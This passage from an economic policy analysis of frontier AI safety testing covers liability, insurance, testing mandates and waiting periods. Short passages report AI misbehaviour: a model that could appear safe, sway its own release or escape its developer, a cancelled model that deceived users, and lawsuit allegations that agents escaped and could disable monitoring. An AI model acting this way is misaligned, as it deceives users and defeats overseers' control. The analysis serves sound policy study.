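The pattern partly fits the prediction about followers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have led the field, have all nine elements, while xAI and Cohere, which have usually trailed them, have fewer. But G42, which is not a leading developer of models, also has all nine.

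A policy can contain an element and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could promise much more without inventing anything new. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

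A developer that publishes little may be free-riding, unable to test, or testing and keeping the results private. Free-riding should affect when a developer launches, because a developer that relies on outside evidence has to wait for it. If a government institute evaluates a model only after anyone can download it, the developer launched without that evidence and can use it only for its next model.

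A developer that skips its own safety testing could be relying on a rival whose similar model has been on sale for months without an accident. That record is weaker evidence about an open-weight model, because the rival's filters and monitoring may have prevented accidents, and users who download a model can remove such protections. If the correlation between the two models' risks is only 0.3, the rival's safe launch lowers a 20% risk only to 14%, which is too high for a launch with a liability of 9.

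A lack of resources plausibly explains why small companies skip safety tests, especially when a test needs a laboratory and dozens of participants. It is a poor explanation for NVIDIA, which could easily afford a schedule of evaluations. NVIDIA may instead consider its models less dangerous than those already on the market. The real options models predict that it would skip even a free test if its prior estimate of the risk were low enough.

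The hardest explanation to rule out is that developers ran tests but did not publish the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with bad results stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell them from firms that never tested. A developer worried about lawsuits or rivals might withhold good results too. Both comparisons cover written policies, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not match what companies do. Neither comparison can show whether a company that published no test results ran many tests or none.

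Little evidence so far also supports the prediction that developers test less when others will test for them. Outside evaluators have the deepest access to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also publish many of their own tests. This does not refute the prediction, because these companies have unusually capable models and chose to invite the evaluators in. A better check would compare a company's own testing before and after outsiders arrive, but nobody has published the staffing and spending figures needed.

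### Open weights

The irreversible version of the single-developer model predicts more testing before a developer publishes an AI system's weights. In the earlier example, with a liability of 9 and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, the developer tests first if the risk is above 5.8%, down from 12.2%.

OpenAI acted as predicted when it postponed its open-weight model. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that the company delayed the release a second time, about a week before the planned date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, publishing a model's weights can also require a new evaluation. The framework suggests that testers try retraining such a model for harmful purposes, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

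However, publishing the weights may also reduce the developer's liability, because other companies run the model, users alter it, and a victim may struggle to show whose version caused the harm. In the example, if publishing cuts the developer's liability from 9 to below 4, the developer becomes more willing to skip the test than one that hosts its model. At a liability of 1, it launches untested at risks up to 36%, even though nobody can undo the launch. The harm to society may be as large as before or larger.

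The models therefore predict that an open-weight developer will be careful only if it expects to bear the losses from any damage, as a company with a valuable brand and a large hosted business might. A newcomer that publishes weights to attract attention has less to lose, which gives it a reason to skip the test. It has a second reason if it is following a rival with a similar model.

### Clauses about rivals

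*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this sentence when it appeared. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying it when it classified GPT-6 Astra in September.

To relax its safeguards under the full policy, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must then judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause concerns safeguards rather than tests, so OpenAI would still have to evaluate its model.

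The reasoning resembles Tan's model of shared catastrophe, in which holding back does not protect against a rival's launch. If criminals can already get the same help from a careless developer's system, strict safeguards elsewhere prevent less harm. The argument is reasonable if the two systems are equally capable and equally easy to get.

Two developers with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. But one careless developer could lead all the others to relax their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, though it may fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% risk of a severe attack, and five other developers each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could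 consider its own contribution too small to matter, even though together they would raise the risk to 15%.

Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders can at least see whether it has used the clause.

### When the model is already at work inside the company

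A developer that delays a public launch can still use the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the greatest danger may begin with this internal use. A company could use a new model for AI research that produces a more capable successor, whose goals would depend on those of the model that helped build it. If the first model had harmful goals, testing the successor before its public launch might be too late. By then, the successor might be able to appear safe, influence the decision about its own release or escape from the company.

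Meanwhile, fewer people understand what the best models can do, and only a small group can use them. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. In its view, releasing Mythos earlier would have been better because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

A developer that can use a system internally also gives up less by delaying its public launch. Suppose two fifths of a safe system's value comes from internal use, such as writing code and running experiments. A delay then holds up only the other three fifths. If the internal use does no harm and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, the risk above which the developer tests before launching falls from 12.2% to 7.7%. A long public delay is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks. It may also protect people less than it appears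 to, because the company exposes itself and others to an untested model by using it internally.

Early public release gives criminals access to the model, and the essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. Early release also gives rivals a tool for their own AI research, which the essay describes as plausibly its biggest drawback. A company that gets used to delaying launches may also find it easier to delay internal use later.

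Landolt and colleagues' game supports the opposite policy for cybersecurity, since defenders gain from the gap in capabilities that the essay proposes closing. Sharing a model with selected partners is a possible compromise, but the essay argues that this misses most of the benefits of a public release. The better policy probably depends on the danger, since restricting access makes more sense against computer criminals than against a model with harmful goals that is already doing its developer's research.

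OpenAI has partly answered the essay's objection. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and described "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored, one of the few published figures for the resources that safety work requires.

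In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such frontier training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's formal commitments are narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, covers released models but only "in some cases" those OpenAI uses internally.

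### Why the companies held back

The profit-based models can explain much of this caution without assuming that developers care about the public. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. After such an incident, a developer should expect to lose more from the next one, and higher liability makes it test more and shelve more.

OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation. This explanation fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that deceived its users could have damaged sales of OpenAI's other products. It fits the training pause less well, because customers do not see how a company trains its models. But OpenAI announced the pause publicly, so it may have hoped to gain trust.

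The evidence about staff pressure is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people in senior ethics and safety roles who had recently left OpenAI, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. Departures can push a company to show that it takes safety seriously, but they can also leave it with fewer people to run tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

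OpenAI has not always become more cautious. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. A change in the perceived danger or in the expected cost of an accident could explain both the shorter reviews and the later cancellation, whereas a fixed commitment to safety would not easily explain both.

*Beware delaying public deployment* attributes the delay of Claude Fable to US export controls and the delay of GPT-5.6 to government restrictions, but it describes Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as voluntary. Government demands therefore cannot fully explain that decision, although Anthropic may have expected such demands.

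Safety motives probably also played some part. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign that a laboratory could give itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and it identifies market pressure as one limit on how long such efforts would last. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI's position is consistent with both a sincere wish for more caution and a wish to bind rivals to the same rules.

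These motives would be easier to separate if a rival released a comparable model while a developer was still holding back its own. The launch would immediately raise the commercial cost of waiting. A developer concerned mainly with safety should change its plans only if it learned something about the risk from the launch or if the launch made its own restraint less useful, and it should be able to explain which.

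## Liability, insurance and shared prizes

A government that wants developers to test more can change what they lose from an unsafe launch or what they gain from an early one, without finding out why they skip tests. Courts change the loss by making a developer pay for harm, and insurers change it by charging more for riskier systems. An agreement to share the profits of a race would reduce the gain from winning it.

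### How much a developer should pay

It might seem that a developer should pay for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues show that it should pay less, because it also receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safe system earns its developer 1 per period and gives users a further benefit of C, while an accident costs society D. To society, an untested launch is worth

(1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD

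To the developer, it is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL. Dividing society's value by 1 + C gives exactly the developer's value if

L = D / (1 + C)

The same step applies to the value of testing first. Dividing every value by the same number does not change which is highest, so at this level of liability the developer launches, tests or shelves whenever society would want it to.

If an accident costs society 30 and users gain 2 per period, the correct liability is 10. With that liability, two equal periods and only a weak test available, launching untested is profitable for the developer at prior risks below 2/12, or 16.7%. Liability for the full 30 would lower that limit to 6.3%, so at a risk of 10% the developer would shelve a system whose launch is worth 2.4 to society.

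The correct liability would cover only a third of victims' losses, so someone else would have to pay the rest. Courts normally try to make the injurer pay in full, and they would struggle to measure what users gain from an AI system.

The formula also leaves out the test fee. In the example, a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems is worth at most 0.5 to the developer and three times as much to society. If the test costs 1, the developer will refuse to run it even when its liability is correct and society would gain. A subsidy could make the test worthwhile for the developer.

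### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose the developer in the example would go bankrupt after losing 5. A court could still order it to pay 10, but its owners would lose no more than 5. With a weak test, they would launch untested at risks up to 2/7, or 28.6%. At a risk of 20%, they would expect to gain 0.6 from a launch that costs society 1.2. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed its incentives in a 1986 article.

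| Most the developer can lose | Weak test: launches untested below | 80% test: launches untested below | 80% test: shelves above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 20.0% | 50.0% |

With the better test, the developer that can lose only 5 skips testing at risks between 11.1% and 20%, where it would otherwise have tested. At risks between 33.3% and 50%, it tests systems it should have shelved and releases those that pass.

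Liability works worst for the largest accidents, and a tougher law would not help, because the developer can lose only 5 however much harm it causes. If the harm to society doubled to 60, the correct liability would be 20, and the limit for an untested launch with a weak test should fall to 9.1%. The actual limit would stay at 28.6%.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an effect in the opposite direction. If an accident would bankrupt a firm, its owners would lose any unspent money anyway, so spending it on a test costs them less. The effect is small when accidents are rare. If a launch has a 3% chance of bankrupting the developer, each dollar spent on testing still costs the owners about 97 cents.

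Trout also asked which AI developers would be judgment-proof after a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not have, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have refused. Trout concluded that a lack of assets is not the main reason large developers take too little care. The race for market share, overconfident founders and the benefit that competitors get from a firm's safety research all seemed more important.

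That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. A disaster costing $2 trillion would exceed the net assets of every company on Trout's list, as well as the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, which is roughly $1.1 trillion.

### When compulsory insurance leads to testing

A judgment-proof developer has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay, so Trout argues that the government would have to make insurance compulsory. The developer would then pay for a possible accident in advance, through premiums, while it still can. Whether compulsory insurance leads to testing depends on what the insurer can observe.

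The table shows a developer's expected profit when the prior risk is 15%, the legal liability is 10, and a free test catches 80% of unsafe systems. The insurer knows the prior risk and covers the whole liability.

| Developer's position | Launch untested | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Can lose at most 5, no insurance | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Insured, premium depends on testing | 0.20 | 0.55 |
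| Insured, premium of 1.5 either way | 0.20 | −0.47 |

Without insurance, the developer that can lose only 5 skips the test. If the insurer can confirm that the developer has tested, the insurer can cut the premium from 1.5 to about 0.34, the loss it expects from a system that has passed, and testing becomes the better choice. If the insurer charges 1.5 regardless, testing saves the developer the premium only when a bad result stops the launch, and that saving is not worth a period's delay.

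Even the fixed premium can prevent the most reckless launches, though it doesn't lead to any tests. At risks above 16.7%, the insurer would have to charge more than the developer expects to earn, so the developer would shelve the system.

Insurers have to spend money to learn how careful their customers are, and Trout finds that they do so mainly when a single policy exposes them to a large loss. Policies above about $100 million get far more attention than small ones. Competition can reduce this effort, because insurers too can free-ride on each other's work. Once one insurer has helped a customer become safer, another can offer that customer a lower premium.

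Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, as an insurer that overcame these problems. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout also cites studies of pollution insurance. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to have made firms more careful, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made them less so.

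Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. Ideally they would do so through one specialised insurer that they own together, and none could use its own subsidiary as its insurer. A broad mandate would do less, because customers and ordinary liability already give developers reasons to avoid small, frequent harms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may have a commercial interest in such rules.

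Insurers are unlikely to offer this cover without a mandate. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and to cap the payment for any single claim. Insurers have priced some rare disasters reasonably well once they recognised the risk, but the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. Premiums for AI catastrophes would probably be guesses at first, but they could still reward testing if insurers charged clearly less for systems that had passed a good test.

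### What happens as liability approaches zero

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to companies that use AI agents and have to decide how much of the agents' work to check. With some letters changed, the company chooses its checking budget to minimise

cost of checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A

Here A is the amount of work the agents do, s is the share of it that the company can verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. The "priced liability wedge", ℓ, is the extent to which unverified risk raises the company's own costs. Lawsuits, insurance requirements, disclosure rules and damage to the company's reputation can all increase it.

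Suppose agents perform 1,000 tasks and get 100 of them wrong, each error does harm worth 1, and checking a share s of the tasks costs 50s². If the company bears a share ℓ of the harm, its best choice is to check a share ℓ of the tasks. It checks half of them if it bears half of the harm, and 5% if it bears 5%. As ℓ approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum, which Catalini and colleagues call the central market failure of an economy run by AI agents.

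In their formula, more liability always leads to more checking, but only because the amount of work the agents do is fixed. A developer can also shelve the system. At a prior risk of 15%, a developer with the 80% test launches untested if its liability is below about 7, tests if it is between 7 and 28, and shelves the system if it is above 28. More liability therefore leads to more testing only within a certain range, and never does so if the test's detection rate is below the critical rate.

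### Correct liability with two firms

A liability that is correct for a single firm does not stop two firms from racing. In the earlier race at a 12% risk, both firms skipped a perfect, free test. They faced a liability of 9, which would be correct for a single firm if users gained 2 per period and an accident cost society 27.

Society's gain is then three times the firms' joint profit. Society gains 2.7 if both firms hold back and test, and 2.1 if both launch early. Correct liability makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm still chooses what is best for itself.

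Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the causes of the race. Governments could support open-weight models, which would give customers alternatives to the market leader, although nobody can withdraw such models once they are released. They could also give academic researchers more computing power and data, so that fewer systems shared the same flaws. In the example, the first firm's market share would have to fall from 75% to below about 62% before each firm would hold back regardless of what its rival did. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments can change these conditions enough, and see a case for direct regulation.

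Raising liability above the correct level for a single firm could also work, although they do not propose it. At a risk of 12%, a liability of about 11 would make each firm hold back regardless of what its rival does. But to find that number, a regulator would need to know the first-mover advantage and the correlation between the systems' risks. The higher liability would also be too high for a developer without a close rival, which would then delay systems with risks between 8.3% and 10% that society would want it to launch at once.

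### Liability for a shared catastrophe

In Tan's race to AGI, a catastrophe hurts both players equally, so the ruin cost (R) cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Tan's first remedy is a liability that only the leader owes. The value of leading becomes

k(1 − λ)V − λ(R + L) − I

and the value of following does not change. Subtracting one from the other shows that leading is better if

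V > (I + λL) / [(2k − 1)(1 − λ)]

A planner who counts both players' losses would want AGI launched only if

V > (I + 2λR) / (1 − λ)

If the winner takes everything (k = 1), the two thresholds are equal when the liability L is twice the ruin cost R, because a launch endangers two players.

In the earlier example, with a risk of 20%, a deployment cost of 10 and a ruin cost of 100, the threshold for leading was 12.5. A liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, the same as the planner's threshold. Smaller liabilities still help. For example, a liability of 50 raises the threshold to 25.

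The double liability shifts the suicide region, where a player prefers to lead although it expects to lose by doing so, from values of V between 12.5 and 37.5 to values between 62.5 and 87.5. Tan concludes that the liability eliminates the region, but it also makes leading less profitable. If V is 70, a player expects −14 from leading and −20 from following, so it still launches at a loss. But the launch is now worth 6 to the two players together, if the liability counts as a transfer to someone else rather than a cost. The double liability therefore prevents launches that are bad for the players jointly, but it does not end the pressure to go first.

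A more basic objection is that nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster. Tan accepts this and proposes that the leader hand over the money before launch, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, whose capital is forfeited if a specified event occurs. The event would be a launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

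The deposit solves the problem of collection and also reduces the amount required. Under Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, but a leader that launches without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit. The deposit therefore needs to equal only the expected loss, 2λR, which is 40 in the example instead of 200.

No player could afford even the smaller deposit if R stood for the ruin of the whole world. Tan considers liability most useful for severe disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A player that expects to lose all its power by coming second might also consider the deposit worth paying. The scheme deters uncertified launches, which are the same as unsafe launches only if the certifier's tests are good.

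### Sharing the winner's prize

Tan's other remedy gives the follower a share of the prize, so that coming second is less costly. If the follower receives a share s, then k = 1 − s, and without any liability a player prefers to lead if

V > I / [(1 − 2s)(1 − λ)]

Setting this threshold equal to the planner's gives the share the follower should receive:

s = λR / (I + 2λR)

In the example, this is 20/50, or 40%. If the ruin cost is 1,000, it is about 49%. A player that leads at the planner's threshold now also breaks even itself. Sharing the prize therefore eliminates the suicide region, while liability only moved it.

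The follower's share approaches one half as the ruin cost grows. With an exactly equal split, neither player would prefer to lead, because only the leader pays the cost of deployment. Tan argues that too much caution is acceptable when the alternative is an existential risk, since a delay postpones benefits but ruin is permanent. The argument is weaker for ordinary products, because developers may never launch useful systems if the reward for going first is too small.

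Tan models such an agreement on the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 to distribute very large profits from AI for the common good. To slow a race much, however, the payment has to reach the loser. If the leader gave 40% of the prize to the public and nothing to its rival, the threshold for leading would rise from 12.5 only to about 21, because coming second would be as bad as before.

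The agreement also has to remain enforceable after one player wins. Tan assumes that the first player to control AGI would dominate every other field, including military power. That player could refuse to share, and a rival that expected this would race as if there were no agreement. A promise to share seems more credible between companies under one legal system, or if the players exchange ownership stakes before anyone knows who will win.

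### Where liability stands in court

California's suit against OpenAI concerns harm during testing, not a product launched without testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

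California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make the company give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Taking away profits is a weak deterrent by itself, because a company that sometimes escapes detection still gains on average. The civil penalties that California also seeks could offset that gain. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

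If the suit succeeds, testing will become riskier for developers. For the earlier system with a 20% risk, testing was worth 0.44 before subtracting the fee and the cost of any accident during the test. If an unsafe system has a one in ten chance of causing such an accident, a cost of 22 per accident would make the test worthless. Better containment that cut the chance to one in fifty would raise the value to 0.35. Liability for accidents during tests could therefore lead developers to test more safely or to test less, depending on how much containment costs.

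California uses much of what OpenAI knew as evidence against the company. The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade and its admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. In a separate suit, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed to market ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

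These are allegations, and they do not settle whether having tested helps or hurts a defendant. They do suggest that a company is in a bad position if it finds a danger and carries on. But ignorance does not look like a safe defence either, since California also blames OpenAI for missing signs that its agents had escaped, and for learning of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

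The value of testing also depends on the legal standard. A firm under strict liability pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so testing helps mainly by preventing harm. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a record of good tests, and of acting on the results, can also be a defence.

Such a defence could change the decision to skip a test. In the earlier example with an 8% risk and a liability of 9, a reversible untested launch was worth 1.12 and the 80% test 0.78. Testing would become the better choice if courts made a developer that had not tested pay more than about 13.3 for the same accident, while one that had tested still paid 9.

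Developers might run tests only for the sake of the defence. If the liability without a test were 18, even a test that catches 30% of unsafe systems would be worth running, provided courts accepted it as reasonable care. Trout notes that liability insurers have sometimes encouraged this kind of box-ticking. A court that wanted to reward testing would have to judge how good the test was, as well as whether the developer had run one.

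## Testing mandates, waiting periods and public evaluation

Liability and insurance change what a launch costs, but the developer still decides whether to launch using its own estimate of the risk. A developer that underestimates the risk will launch too often even if liability is set correctly. A regulator can instead use its own estimate to decide who may use a new system and when. It can also change what developers know by ordering tests, publishing results or running evaluations itself.

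### Why a tax on expected harm fails

Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a firm imposes on others. Guerreiro and colleagues examined such taxes in a model where the developer may be more optimistic about the risk than society is and the regulator cannot see what the developer believes.

One version of the tax charges for harm after it has happened, much like full liability. Suppose an accident costs the developer 9, a safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, and the regulator puts the risk of an accident at 25%. The regulator then values an untested launch at −0.75. A developer that puts the risk at 5% expects to pay 0.45 in tax and values the same launch at 1.45, so it launches without testing.

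The regulator can avoid this by charging in advance, based on its own estimate. Such a charge can stop a full launch, but it doesn't correct the size of a trial release, because an optimistic developer expects good news from a trial and therefore overvalues what it will learn. For the earlier system with a 25% risk, the best trial covered about 6% of users. Even if the charge made each trial user cost the developer what the regulator thinks that user costs society, a developer that is 95% sure the system is safe would choose a trial with about 10% of users.

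To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily. It can't ask them what they believe, because every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less tax. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a single tax rate, set for the average developer, generally makes trials too large or too small. For the final release, the best tax is either zero or the developer's entire revenue, which amounts to approving or banning the system.

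### Limited release, then approval

Their alternative has two stages. The regulator first decides, by its own estimate, whether the system is safe enough to release to everyone. If not, it sets a maximum number of trial users. After the trial, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

In the example, the regulator would cap the trial at 6% of users. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial of that size or larger, so it runs one at the cap. The regulator gets the trial it wants without knowing how optimistic each developer is. The rule also works for developers that could not pay for the harm they cause, because it does not rely on fines.

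Guerreiro and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar schemes. Governments have also confined self-driving cars to pilot programmes in particular areas.

The cap limits how many people a trial can harm, but it does not require developers to run one. This makes no difference in the model, because developers always want some kind of trial. If a trial had a substantial fixed cost, the regulator would also have to require it.

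The rule also treats the regulator's estimate as correct. A regulator that is too pessimistic will block useful systems, and one influenced by the industry may approve dangerous ones. In a 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how innovative its system would be, with more innovative systems carrying more uncertainty. Testing and approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator became involved.

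### A duty to test and a duty to publish

In the earlier example of a thousand developers, the test cost 0.15 for half of them and 1 for the rest. A duty to publish test results stopped all testing, and customers bought 200 unsafe systems.

Suppose the government adds a duty to test. The 500 developers with the cheaper test run it and sell the 400 systems that pass. The other 500 leave the market because the test costs more than they can expect to earn. No unsafe systems are sold, but customers also lose 400 safe ones. The total gain to customers and developers, after costs, falls from 300 to 125. The duty is worthwhile only if each of the 200 unsafe systems would have done more than about 0.9 of harm to other people.

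In this example, a duty to test would have the same effect without a duty to publish, because customers would know that a seller who published nothing had a bad result. But this works only if customers care about the danger. Someone who buys a system to write computer code may not mind that it can also help a stranger make a weapon, so the government would need to see the results itself.

A testing mandate also has to define what counts as a test. Otherwise, developers have reason to choose the quickest and cheapest one. If 12% of systems are unsafe and developers run an instant test that catches a tenth of those, 108 unsafe systems per thousand developed reach the market instead of 120.

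### What a waiting period changes

A government could also ban launches for a fixed period after a developer finishes its system. The developer then loses the early profit whether or not it tests, so testing no longer reduces its sales.

This matters most for weak tests. If both periods count equally in Choi and colleagues' model, a developer that can withdraw its system never uses a test that catches only 30% of unsafe systems. The table shows the results of adding a ban on first-period launches to that model, with a liability of 9 and a free test.

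| Prior risk | Value of launching untested at once | Value of testing first | Choice without a ban | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.12 | 0.42 | Launch untested | Test |
| 12% | 0.68 | 0.12 | Launch untested | Test |
| 15% | 0.35 | −0.10 | Launch untested | Shelve |
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.46 | Shelve | Shelve |

The developer launches without testing at any risk below 18.2% if there is no ban. Under the ban, it tests at risks up to 13.7% and shelves anything riskier.

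If the test costs 0.1, the developer tests only when the risk is between 3.7% and 12.3%. When the risk is lower, it waits until the required period ends and launches without testing. So although a waiting period lowers the cost of testing, it does not replace a duty to test.

Whether the ban helps society depends on how good the test is. Suppose, as before, that users of a safe system gain 1 per period and an accident costs society 90. At a risk of 8%, an untested launch is worth −3.5 to society. If the ban leads the developer to use a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, the value rises to 0.4. With the test that catches only 30%, it rises to just −3.2, and society would be better off if the developer shelved the system. If the developer's liability were correct, its choice would already be the best one for society, so the ban could only make things worse.

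A waiting period can also stop a race. In the earlier race at a 12% risk, a waiting period that covered both firms would raise each firm's expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.45 without requiring them to trust each other.

### Can a waiting period make systems worse?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion about waiting periods. In Qi's model, two firms decide when to stop developing their systems and release them. Quality rises with development time, and better systems do less harm. A firm's payoff is

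discount for delay × quality × market share

In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its system reaches 91% of the highest possible quality. Two competing firms would both release at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality is 93%.

Qi then adds a waiting period of 0.19 between announcing a finished system and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, just as a drug company can no longer change a medicine's formula after submitting it for review. Qi concludes that firms would announce at 0.19 so they could still release at 0.38, and that quality would fall to 17%.

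Qi's own payoffs do not support the conclusion that firms would announce earlier. The waiting period delays income for the leader and the follower alike, so it reduces both payoffs by the same percentage and does not change when leading becomes as attractive as following. Both firms should still stop development at 0.38 and release the same 32% system at 0.57. A foreign rival that faced no waiting period might give a firm some reason to hurry, but with Qi's figures, finishing early enough to beat that rival would be worth 0.12, less than the 0.21 from coming second with a good system.

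Even with this correction, a waiting period does not improve quality in Qi's model. The main difference from the example based on Choi and colleagues is that Qi's firms learn nothing during the wait and cannot improve their systems, whereas the developer in that example runs a test and drops the system if it fails. Qi accepts that a delay would raise quality if firms could keep working, and that a review that screened out bad systems might be worth the wait.

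Qi also sketches a version in which quality changes unpredictably. Continuing development then has option value, because a firm can postpone its release after a setback. Freezing the system at the announcement removes that option. A regulator could preserve it by letting the developer repair faults during the waiting period, as long as the developer retests the repaired system.

Qi prefers a minimum quality standard. In the example, a standard of 93% leads both firms to release at the best time for society. A tax equal to the harm moves the release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because each firm still wants to be first. The tax closes 54% of the welfare gap between the unregulated outcome and the best one.

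A standard requires a reliable way of measuring safety, and Qi assumes in the model that one exists. Qi notes that the European Union has had trouble agreeing on technical standards for AI, and that a vague standard may in practice work as a delay.

### Public evaluation without crowding out

The earlier example assumed a 20% risk, a liability of 9 and a test fee of 0.3. Developers' own test caught 80% of unsafe systems, but they stopped using it once outsiders caught more than 79%. An evaluator can exceed that rate without causing developers to drop their own tests if it changes what they get for free.

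The table applies the example to a public evaluator that can catch 90% of unsafe systems. Of every 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, and the two tests miss faults independently unless the design specifies otherwise.

| What the evaluator does | Do developers test? | Unsafe systems launched |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates every system and publishes before launch | No | 20 |
| Evaluates only systems whose developers have submitted their own results | Yes | 4 |
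| Looks only for faults that the developer's test cannot find, and catches 90% of them | Yes | 4 |
| Evaluates every system and pays two thirds of the developer's fee | Yes | 4 |
| Evaluates every system but publishes after launch | Yes | 40 |
| Audits the developer's test without running its own | Yes | 40 |

Requiring a developer to submit its own test results before the outside evaluation works because a developer that skips its test gets no outside evidence either and would have to shelve its system. The developer's expected profit falls from 0.62 to 0.46, but 16 fewer unsafe systems reach the market. The thousand tests cost 300 in total, so the requirement is worthwhile if each of the 16 avoided accidents would cost society more than about 19. The evaluator must check the submitted results, because a developer could otherwise submit results from a worthless test.

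An evaluator that looks only for what the developer's test misses makes that test more valuable. The evaluator catches 18% of all unsafe systems, too few to justify a launch without the developer's own test. This role suits a government institute with secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The reviews by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation include access to the developer's own models and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

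Only a large subsidy would get developers to run their own test when the evaluator is this good. Paying half of the fee raises the threshold for free-riding only to just under 90%, so they would still skip it.

If the evaluator publishes its results late, developers are no longer tempted to wait for them, but most of the benefit of the results is lost. The evaluator would find 36 of the 40 unsafe systems only after people had started using them. Late publication may be tolerable for systems that the developer can withdraw, but it is a poor choice for downloadable weights.

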